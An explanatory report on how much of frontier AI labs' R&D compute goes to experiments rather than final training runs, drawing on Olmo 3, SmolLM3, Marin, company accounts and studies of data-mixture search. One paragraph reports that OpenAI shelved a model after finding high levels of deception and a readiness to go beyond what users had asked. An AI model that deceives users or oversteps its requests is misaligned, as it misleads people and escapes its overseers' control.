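# Compute spent on experiments in frontier AI training, and why more researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress

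## How a frontier model is developed and what counts as a wasted experiment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which specialized chips run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The computing work that goes into them, called compute, is among the largest costs for the companies that build them.

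Most R&D compute does not go into training released models. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, which is the run or runs that produce the weights of a released model. Compute spent outside the final run, on trials, crashed runs and models that stay in-house, is development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of three AI companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured a development share of 82% for Olmo 3, a family of open models.

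AI companies spend much of their compute on runs that nobody outside the company will ever use. Hiring more researchers to choose better experiments doesn't solve this, partly because the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building a small open model called SmolLM3, describes a standard trial that trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (word fragments) and occupies eight chips for about a day and a half. The 192 chips that the company set aside for trials could therefore finish about 16 of these a day, and twice as many researchers would bring twice as many proposals to the same 16 slots. The new researchers might still help by proposing better trials or inventing tests that need less compute. Hugging Face also estimates that two or three people with enough chips could pretrain a model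 like Meta's Llama 3 today, but they would be repeating a known recipe, which is a different task from finding a new one.

### The stages and their choices

Frontier companies publish little about how they work, so the best-documented example is a smaller project, Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released the models with their data, code and training logs, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of development.

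In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages. Before the run, the developer chooses the architecture (the layout of the network), the data mixture (the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on) and the training schedule (how the data, batch size and learning rate change during the run). The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The Olmo 3 team drew on a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens to build a mix of about 6 trillion, of which 76% was web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. The team also decided to repeat the best web documents at most seven times.

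Mid-training continues on a much smaller dataset, 100 billion tokens in this case, that is richer in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. Data that improves one skill can weaken another. When Ettinger and colleagues tried a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning, the coding score was 35.6, compared with 31.2 for the mix they finally used, but the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions was 69.6, compared with 77.4. A further short stage increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

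Post-training comes last. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to train the model to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers must choose the examples, the pairs, the scoring rules and a learning rate for each stage, with little theory to guide them. Ettinger and colleagues say they ran these stages several times for that reason. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

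The stages use very different amounts of compute. Morrison and colleagues logged the final runs of Olmo 3 32B Think, the reasoning version with 32 billion parameters, in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy.

| Stage | Tokens in the final run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 |
| Mid-training (two runs, merged) | 100 billion each | 29,058 |
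| Long-context extension | 100 billion | 23,497 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs, merged) | about 22 billion each | 18,070 |
| Preference optimization | – | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 19 billion | 95,900 |

Pretraining takes 86% of the total compute, so it is the stage developers most want to avoid repeating. Much of the experimenting beforehand is meant to reduce the risk that they will have to.

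### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

GPU-hours measure how long a developer holds the chips. The work that the chips perform has its own unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. The model does one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working backward through the network to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic the model uses to relate tokens to one another, but this part is small unless the texts are very long.

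Utilization connects the two units. It is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run actually achieves:

utilization = FLOP ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second)

According to Ettinger and colleagues, the team stopped the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. The run therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so they could have performed 3.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 1.05 million GPU-hours used, which implies a utilization of about 28%. Morrison and colleagues label it a run of 6 trillion tokens, which is the rounded size of the data mix. Using that number would raise the estimates to 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 31%.

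The team reports 41% utilization for a run going at full speed, when each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second. At that pace, 5.5 trillion tokens would need about 780,000 GPU-hours. Crashes, restarts and slow stretches presumably account for most of the other 270,000, though the two records do not match exactly. The team's timeline, 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, adds up to about 980,000 GPU-hours, which would put utilization at 30%.

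The third unit is dollars, which are calculated from GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this pretraining run cost about $2.1 million. The choice of unit affects any claim about how much compute experiments use, because a job that hangs overnight uses up GPU-hours and money but performs almost no FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that experiments generally keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so development's share is probably lower in FLOP than in dollars.

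### The life of a research idea

Developers test ideas because intuition about training data and network design is unreliable. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers from arXiv, which can make small models worse despite looking like ideal training text, perhaps because the papers' style is so narrow. The company's rule is to change a proven recipe only after a test shows that the change helps. The usual test is an ablation, a training run that changes or removes one ingredient and keeps the rest the same. When ablations on the full-size model would take too much compute, developers use proxy runs, which are small runs that help them predict the results of a large one. Moonshot, a Chinese company, ran some of the ablations for its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 on a model with 3 billion parameters.

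The development of CraneMath, one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3, shows the whole process. The idea came from another group, which had published SwallowMath, a collection of mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model. Ettinger and colleagues tested the data by briefly continuing the training of an existing model on SwallowMath mixed with ordinary web text. The model's score rose by 16.0 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and by 24.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both gains are relative to the model before the trial, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the new data. SwallowMath's license was too restrictive, so the team made its own version, CraneMath, with a different language model. When they repeated the trial with CraneMath, scores rose by 18.5 and 27.4 points.

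The team therefore included the data in a larger run, a full mid-training of 100 billion tokens on a candidate mix, ten times the length of a standard short trial. This step tested how sources behave in combination and whether their benefits survive fine-tuning. The team went through five rounds of such mixes, and the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 in the first to 57.1 in the last. CraneMath made up 5.6% of the final mix. It was one of only five mathematical sources included, out of 25 that the team considered in 80 short trials. The topic proportions that had worked best in pretraining brought no improvement in mid-training and complicated the pipeline, so the team dropped them.

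Small trials are more reliable for ruling out bad changes than for confirming good ones. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, reduce the need for these longer tests but don't eliminate it. Promising ideas therefore use the most compute. They also tend to be tested one after another, because each change that passes becomes part of the baseline for testing the next. A larger staff with enough chips can run trials in parallel, but it still has to wait for each new baseline before testing against it.

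Marin, an open model-building project with roots at Stanford, documents this process publicly in its *Selected Experiment Reports*. The list links experiments to the discussions where they were proposed and to reports on the runs. Many entries also include a one-line conclusion, such as that the Llama 3 tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) is the best choice.

### Four things called waste

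Twenty of those 25 mathematical sources never reached the final model. Whether the trials behind them were wasted depends on the meaning of "wasted", which people apply to at least four things: an informative negative result, a duplicated or badly designed trial, a technical failure, and a finished model that its developer does not release. Some of these are more avoidable than others, so the rest of this report refers to each by its own name.

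A search normally produces some informative negative results. When Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers that separate chat turns in their mid-training data, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model began to emit the markers in its answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. The team learned what to leave out and why, which it could not have learned without running the experiment.

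It is harder to judge whether experiments were wasted in the case of Marin's model with 32 billion parameters, whose training error kept jumping upward. The team limited the size of updates, skipped suspicious ones, rebuilt the optimizer's internal state and then tried a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). None of it worked for long. The failures did suggest that the fault lay in the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and adding a normalization step there, QK-Norm, ended the jumps. The team discarded restarts totaling some 20 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what the finished model trained on, so the diagnosis took little compute. But other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm prevents this trouble, and Marin concedes "some hubris" in having gone without it. The team did have some reason to leave it out, since its own runs at 8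 and 70 billion parameters had been stable.

Badly designed trials are the most avoidable of the four. A run that changes two things at once cannot show which of them mattered, and a noisy benchmark can make a useless change look good. Ettinger and colleagues removed some yes-or-no benchmarks from their test suite after finding that models mostly flipped between the more common answer and the rarer one. Bad comparisons may also mislead a whole field. A study of ten optimizers, published on Marin's report pages, found that the real speedups were well below those claimed. Duplication is harder to judge. A shared log prevents it within a team, but a company cannot avoid repeating trials whose results its rivals keep secret. Some repeats are also deliberate, such as the two mid-training runs of Olmo 3 32B, which differed only in their random seed. Merging them produced a model that scored 2.9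 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 higher than the other.

Technical failures are the clearest case of wasted compute. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens because a bug in the code that splits the model across chips gave each part the same random seed. The error curve had looked normal, and the team noticed the problem only because the model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same point in training. Marin had to repeat a final training phase of 1.07 trillion tokens because test questions had entered the training data through an old cached file and a weak shuffling method had put similar texts next to each other. Checks that take little compute could in principle have caught each of these faults, but chips also break down over weeks of continuous use, which no check can prevent.

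An unreleased model differs from the other cases because its training run may have gone as planned. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond what users had asked for. Under the definitions used here, the decision not to release the model turned the compute for a final training run into development compute. OpenAI still has the weights and the test results, and may learn a good deal from both. To avoid the expense, it would have had to know before training how the model would behave.

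## Accounting records: how much compute goes to experiments

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide compute between experiments and final training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method uses a company's accounts, subtracting the estimated cost of training the models it released from its R&D compute spending for the year. The other uses measurements that a developer has published from its own chips. Both put development at 77% to 90% of the total, but they count different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

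### Estimates from company accounts

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI companies, estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that the company had shown to investors and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for customers). The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, which brought its estimate of R&D compute to $5 billion. Assuming three years would have given $6 billion.

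Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The chip estimate relied partly on satellite images of a data center. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute, so the result for OpenAI depends mostly on GPT-4.5. The ranges for some of the other models are very wide. Epoch AI estimated that training Sora Turbo, a video generator, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

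Denain and Wu, writing for the same institute, repeated the analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending in the process.

| Company | Period of spending | Releases counted | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Apr 2024 – Mar 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
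| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Jan – Dec 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company pays for training some months before the model comes out, so the comparison makes a rough correction by matching spending with releases a quarter later. The R&D compute of any period also includes early work on models that will appear much later. When a company's budget is growing quickly, that work makes the final runs' share look smaller than it would over the whole life of one model.

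The two Chinese companies publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate the FLOP of each final run. Denain and Wu rearrange the utilization formula to turn FLOP into GPU-hours, then multiply by a price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for most models, a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3. They assume a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, but the range is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

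Olmo 3 provides a check on the conversion because it was trained on chips with the same peak speed. Pretraining the 32B model took 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the formula converts to 0.85 million GPU-hours at 35% utilization and 1.98 million at 15%. The run actually took 1.05 million GPU-hours, toward the lower end of that range. Combined with the price range, the formula's estimates put the cost of this one run between $1.3 million and $5.9 million.

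To measure how much such uncertainty affects the shares, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 random combinations of utilization, price and, where a developer had not published enough detail, training FLOP. They used the same utilization and price for all models in each draw, reasoning that both depend mostly on the chips and market of the period. An error in either therefore shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction instead of averaging out.

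MiniMax's higher share comes largely from a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training total for 2025, but 22.6% of $141 million is $32 million, and $18 million is more than half of that. They accept such a high cost mainly because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs fall to 12.2% of R&D compute spending, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total.

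Z.ai's figures, by contrast, probably overstate the share spent on final runs. The company's disclosed total covers fees to outside compute providers but omits the cost of machines it owns, so the full total would be larger. None of these corrections would raise final runs above half of compute spending at any of the three companies.

### Newer disclosures

The estimate for 2024 describes an industry with much smaller compute budgets. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly seven times the 2024 total. Epoch AI still referred readers to its estimate for 2024, though, for the split between experiments and final runs.

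Denain and Wu had hoped that more companies going public would bring better data, and Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing brought some. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If R&D took all the remainder, it cost Anthropic at least about $6 billion in six months. Using press reports, Epoch AI had estimated the company's compute spending for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference.

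These figures separate research from serving customers, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. To do that, an outsider would have to estimate the training cost of each Claude model, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5. Spending is also growing quickly, so any estimate would depend heavily on the lag assumed between spending and release. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, more than for the previous two quarters together.

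*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, recommends that AI companies tell the public how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. For the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much compute went to final runs. A weekly snapshot would also be a poor way to measure that, since a large final run uses many chips for a few months and then none.

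### Measured GPU-hours at Olmo

Developing Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, which Morrison and colleagues could break down by stage because they had the team's own measurements. The total covers models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in an instruction-following version and a version that reasons at length before answering.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development | Development share |
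|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing, with long-context extension | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 67,269 | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

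Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large, yet its trials used more GPU-hours than those of any other stage. In mid-training and data mixing, the team used 39 GPU-hours on trials for every one in a final run. A final mid-training run is short, so a team can repeat it at or near full length while looking for a better mix. Even trials of reinforcement learning use a lot of compute, because the reasoning models had to repeatedly generate answers averaging over 10,000 tokens for scoring.

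An earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), examined the previous Olmo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The team did 813 development runs, averaging about 840 GPU-hours each. About 70% of development's environmental impact came from work on the two largest sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Testing small models takes little compute, but the developers evidently didn't trust them to answer every question.

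The 2026 study reports that development's share of the total rose from about 50% to 82% between the two generations. The 50% is a mistake, because in the 2025 study it is the ratio of development energy to final-training energy (459 megawatt-hours to 913). Development's share of the total was about a third of the energy, or 41% of the GPU-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million), so the actual rise was larger than reported. Part of the rise is due to how the 2025 study classified its runs. Its list of final runs includes six models that the team trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%.

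Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages. They argue that a pipeline with only pretraining has one major cycle of experiments, whereas the Olmo 3 pipeline has at least six, each with its own data choices and settings. Their table only partly supports this. The earlier development work already included experiments on data mixtures and mid-training recipes. Without any of Olmo 3's post-training, development still accounts for 79.5% of the remaining GPU-hours, and including post-training adds less than three percentage points to that share. Most of the rise must have come from heavier experimentation in the earlier stages, especially on mid-training data. The extra stages may have contributed indirectly, for example if the team tested mid-training mixes for their effect on later fine-tuning.

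### What the two methods count

Morrison and colleagues treat the 77% to 90% implied by the company accounts as corroboration of their own 82%. The match supports the broad claim that development takes most of the compute, but the figures cover different things. A company's R&D total includes basic research, products unrelated to its main models and work on future generations, while the Olmo count covers one family of models. The company totals also include generating synthetic training data. The Olmo count excludes it because the team generated its data on a supercomputer with a different type of chip, and could not compare those GPU-hours, about 4.9 million, directly with the rest. Energy use can be compared across chips. Final runs used 1.9 of the 12.3 gigawatt-hours that the whole project consumed, or about 16%.

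The development share also depends on which models a developer releases. Olmo's 7B models count as final runs because the Allen Institute released them publicly. If it had trained them only to prepare for the 32B models, the development share would have been 85%, even though the compute used would have been the same.

Neither method gives development's share of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do. As a rough calculation, if development ran at half the utilization of the final runs, its share at Olmo would drop from 82% of GPU-hours to about 70% of FLOP, and at OpenAI from 90% of spending to about 82% of FLOP. Development would fall below half of all FLOP only if its utilization were less than about a fifth of that of the final runs at Olmo, or about a tenth at OpenAI. It is therefore safe to say that development took up most of the total, whether measured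 in GPU-hours, spending or FLOP, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

Power measurements give some indication of the size of the gap. Development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and 80.9% of the energy, so its chips drew slightly less power on average than those in the final runs. But power is an imperfect guide to arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers draw about 600 watts, nearly as much as in pretraining, although Denain and Wu note that generating answers achieves lower utilization.

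A development share also doesn't measure how much compute a developer wasted. The 97.5% for mid-training and data mixing includes both the trials that identified the useful mathematical sources and those that ruled out the rest, and the table has no separate entries for failures, duplicates or badly designed tests. Final training includes waste too, since it counts crashes and slow stretches in the final run. A developer could lower its development share by skipping useful tests and launching a worse model, or raise it by finding a recipe that needs less compute for the final run.

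### Can a follower skip the search?

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that already knows should be able to build a similar model with much less of it. Denain and Wu describe several ways this knowledge spreads. Developers publish papers, and rumors circulate. Competitors can study a released model's behavior or train on text it generates. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to concentrate. By this argument, companies behind the frontier should run fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs.

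Data from the three companies give this prediction little support. OpenAI, at the frontier in 2024, does have the lowest share of final runs, and MiniMax has the highest. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which would be a way of using the results of another company's experiments. But without Hailuo, MiniMax's estimated share is close to Z.ai's and not far from OpenAI's, and exchanges with Claude are unlikely to explain the spending on Hailuo, which makes video. Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction well either. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because there are only three data points, each with wide error bars.

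Olmo 3 is a partial fourth case. Its developers borrowed many published ideas, including SwallowMath's rewritten mathematics, and still used 82% of their GPU-hours for development. The Allen Institute does research for its own sake and publishes the results, so its share may be higher than that of a company that only wanted to catch up. But even with borrowed ideas, the team had to run its own experiments, such as the repeated trials of SwallowMath and its replacement.

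The share of compute spent on final runs may be the wrong thing to test. A follower that saves compute by copying can use the savings for its own experiments, which would leave the share unchanged even though the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell. The followers spent far less on their searches, about $110 million at MiniMax and $190 million at Z.ai, against $4.5 billion at OpenAI. The resulting models were not equally capable, so the difference overstates the savings. A fairer test would be to compare what leader and follower spent to reach the same performance.

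Evidence of that kind is thin but more favorable to the argument. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The figure for o1 is about ten times higher, but it is a guess.

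Training on a stronger model's output, often called distillation, may bring the largest savings. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to another model. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The method works less well for smaller models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by the factor of ten needed to offset the leading companies' larger budgets.

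Copying takes time as well. A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would spend those months on its next model. Leading companies also learn from others, since they read the literature, hire from smaller rivals and can take whatever they like from open models. A follower can therefore avoid much of the work of rediscovering last year's methods, but copying doesn't reduce the work of testing an idea that nobody has tried yet.

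## Controlled experiments on data mixtures

A developer could in principle find the best data mixture by training a model on every candidate and keeping the winner. There are far too many candidates for that. Suppose a developer has five kinds of text and adjusts the share of each in steps of 10%. Choosing a mixture then means dividing ten equal portions among five kinds, and the number of ways to do this is

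14! ÷ (10! × 4!) = 1,001

If each trial took 1% of the compute of the final run, trying all the mixtures would take about ten times the final run's compute. Steps of 5% would raise the number of mixtures to 10,626. Real searches also involve more kinds of text. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages alone into 24 topics, which allow more than 92 million mixtures in steps of 10%.

Developers therefore try a small sample of mixtures on small models and use statistics to estimate the rest. This takes little compute, but it depends on small models being a good guide to large ones.

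### Predicting a mixture from small runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used regression to search for a good mixture of 17 kinds of text from a public collection called the Pile. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens and a different random mixture, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's error on web text from the 17 proportions. Evaluating the formula for a million new mixtures takes less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, so they could search among mixtures that no model had trained on. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted error and trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of the resulting mixture. It had a lower error than any of 64 models of the same size that they trained on other mixtures.

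The number of small runs mattered more than their length. Predictions from 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each were better than those from 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each, although both sets used the same amount of compute.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the 512 runs together took about 2% of the FLOP of a single run with a billion-parameter model. That may be too low, because Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, found from the published code that the "1 million" models have closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens, which probably explains the difference. If all 15 million count, the search took about 30% of the FLOP of the larger run, by the rule of thumb for training FLOP.

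RegMix assumes that the mixtures that are best for a small model are also best for a large one, which the paper calls rank invariance. Its own test supports this, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and actual order of the 64 larger models, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, avoided the assumption because earlier studies had found that rankings change with model size and training length. They tried to predict the large model's error directly. Their formula for the error on text of kind i is

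errorᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the proportions of the m kinds of text, and the other letters are constants to fit. The constant cᵢ is the error that no change of mixture can remove. Each t measures how one kind of text affects the error on another, and a negative value means it helps. Most pairs in the Pile had little effect on each other, but dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics made models worse at prose.

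Fitting this formula at full size would require many full-size runs, so Ye and colleagues extrapolated in stages. They chose 20 mixtures and trained four models on each, with 70 to 410 million parameters, for 30 billion tokens. For each mixture, they extrapolated the error curves to a longer run and then to a model with 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the mixing formula to the extrapolated errors. The best mixture according to the formula needed 73% as many training steps as the default mixture to reach the same performance, in a run of 100 billion tokens.

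The trials behind that saving took about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule of thumb, including some extra runs to choose the 20 mixtures. Training the model they were meant to improve took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a sixth as much. The search would make sense only for a much larger model. For example, the same trials would add only about a third of 1% to the pretraining compute of Olmo 3 32B. However, the extrapolation would have to hold across a far wider gap in scale than the one Ye and colleagues tested.

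### How often small runs pick the better data

To find out how often a small trial leads to the wrong choice, someone has to train large models on the rejected data too. Developers normally don't, because they run small trials to avoid training so many large models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did it in *DataDecide* for 25 training corpora. Some were well-known public datasets, and others were variants made by removing a source, filtering more strictly for quality or blending two datasets. The team, based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They used three random seeds for each combination of corpus and size, for a total of 1,050 models.

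The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A run of that size takes about 2% of the compute of the larger one, so ranking all 25 corpora this way takes a little more than half the compute of one large run, while ranking them directly takes 25 large runs. Many of the mistakes in the other 20% of pairs presumably involve corpora of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice does little harm.

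The usefulness of a small trial depends heavily on how the models are tested. Small models often score near chance on hard benchmarks, which hides differences between corpora. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, even when it would have chosen another. On several benchmarks, including two for coding, this measure picked the better corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large run's compute. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, where predictions stayed close to chance. A developer choosing mathematical data may therefore need larger trials, or trials that start from a model with some mathematical ability, as in Olmo 3's mid-training experiments.

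Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws fitted to several model sizes, and none made better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. In principle, scaling laws should catch cases where one corpus overtakes another as models grow, which a single-size ranking must get wrong. The curves do seem to cross often, but true crossings are hard to tell from noise. When only the random seed changed, the standard deviation of some billion-parameter models' scores was as high as two percentage points.

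Testing whether small trials work on models of modest size took about 820,000 GPU-hours across the whole suite, nearly four-fifths of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Because the institute released the models and scores, other researchers can test new prediction methods without repeating the runs.

### The search behind Olmo 3's pretraining mixture

Ettinger and colleagues used a modified version of RegMix for Olmo 3. They trained about five times as many proxies as there were kinds of text, each with 30 million parameters and on 3 billion tokens. They then fitted a separate formula for each benchmark task, similar in form to the one in *Data Mixing Laws*, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tasks. They also limited the repetition of any kind of text to roughly four to seven times.

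Chen and colleagues tested the reasons for these choices and found that models of 1 million parameters were too small. Results from these models had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with those from billion-parameter models, compared with about 0.9 for proxies of 15 million parameters or more. They also found that the number of proxy runs needs to grow only in proportion to the number of kinds of text, and they recommend at least three runs for each kind. By that rule, the 24 web topics would need about 75 runs, out of the 92 million possible mixtures.

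The limit on repetition is necessary because a mixture can require more text than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available tokens and 40% of the mixture, a run as long as the whole pool would go through the code eight times. The developers applied the limit only when choosing the final mixture, not to the proxy runs. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the proxy runs too, the final mixture was worse, probably because the narrower range of mixtures made the fitted formula less accurate. Runs whose mixtures were not chosen are therefore not wasted, since every run helps to fit the formula used to choose the final mixture.

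Chen and colleagues also found that the mixture with the best predicted score did not perform best in practice. Billion-parameter models did better when the method moved the mixture partway back toward the data's natural proportions. The formula can evidently distinguish good regions from bad ones but not rank the very best candidates. This may also explain why RegMix reported such a high rank correlation while other studies find that rankings change. Random mixtures differ widely in quality, so they are easy to rank.

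The data kept changing during development, and a new search after every change would have been slow. The team instead froze the proportions it had already found, treated that mixture as a single source, and searched only over how to combine it with the new material. For example, if the existing mixture is 25%, 25% and 50% of three sources and the search gives a new source 60%, the old sources share the remaining 40% in the same ratio, as 10%, 10% and 20%. Ettinger and colleagues did three such rounds, covering web topics, programming languages and finally the topics of scientific PDFs, which were ready much later than the rest. In a simulation with five changes to the data, Chen and colleagues needed 216 proxy runs with this shortcut and 832 without it. The shortcut kept 95% of the improvement that full searches achieved over the natural proportions.

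As a check, Ettinger and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on the new web mixture and on the natural one. The new mixture gave better results on average, although performance was slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The best mixture also depends on which skills the developer prioritizes. When the team gave more weight to question answering, mathematics or coding, the search produced a different mixture each time.

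The proxies take very little compute. Each needs 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 45 minutes on one chip at 20% utilization. A full set of 120 for the web topics would take about 90 GPU-hours, while a single check with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take more than 800. Most of the 97.5% development share for mid-training and data mixing must therefore come from larger tests.

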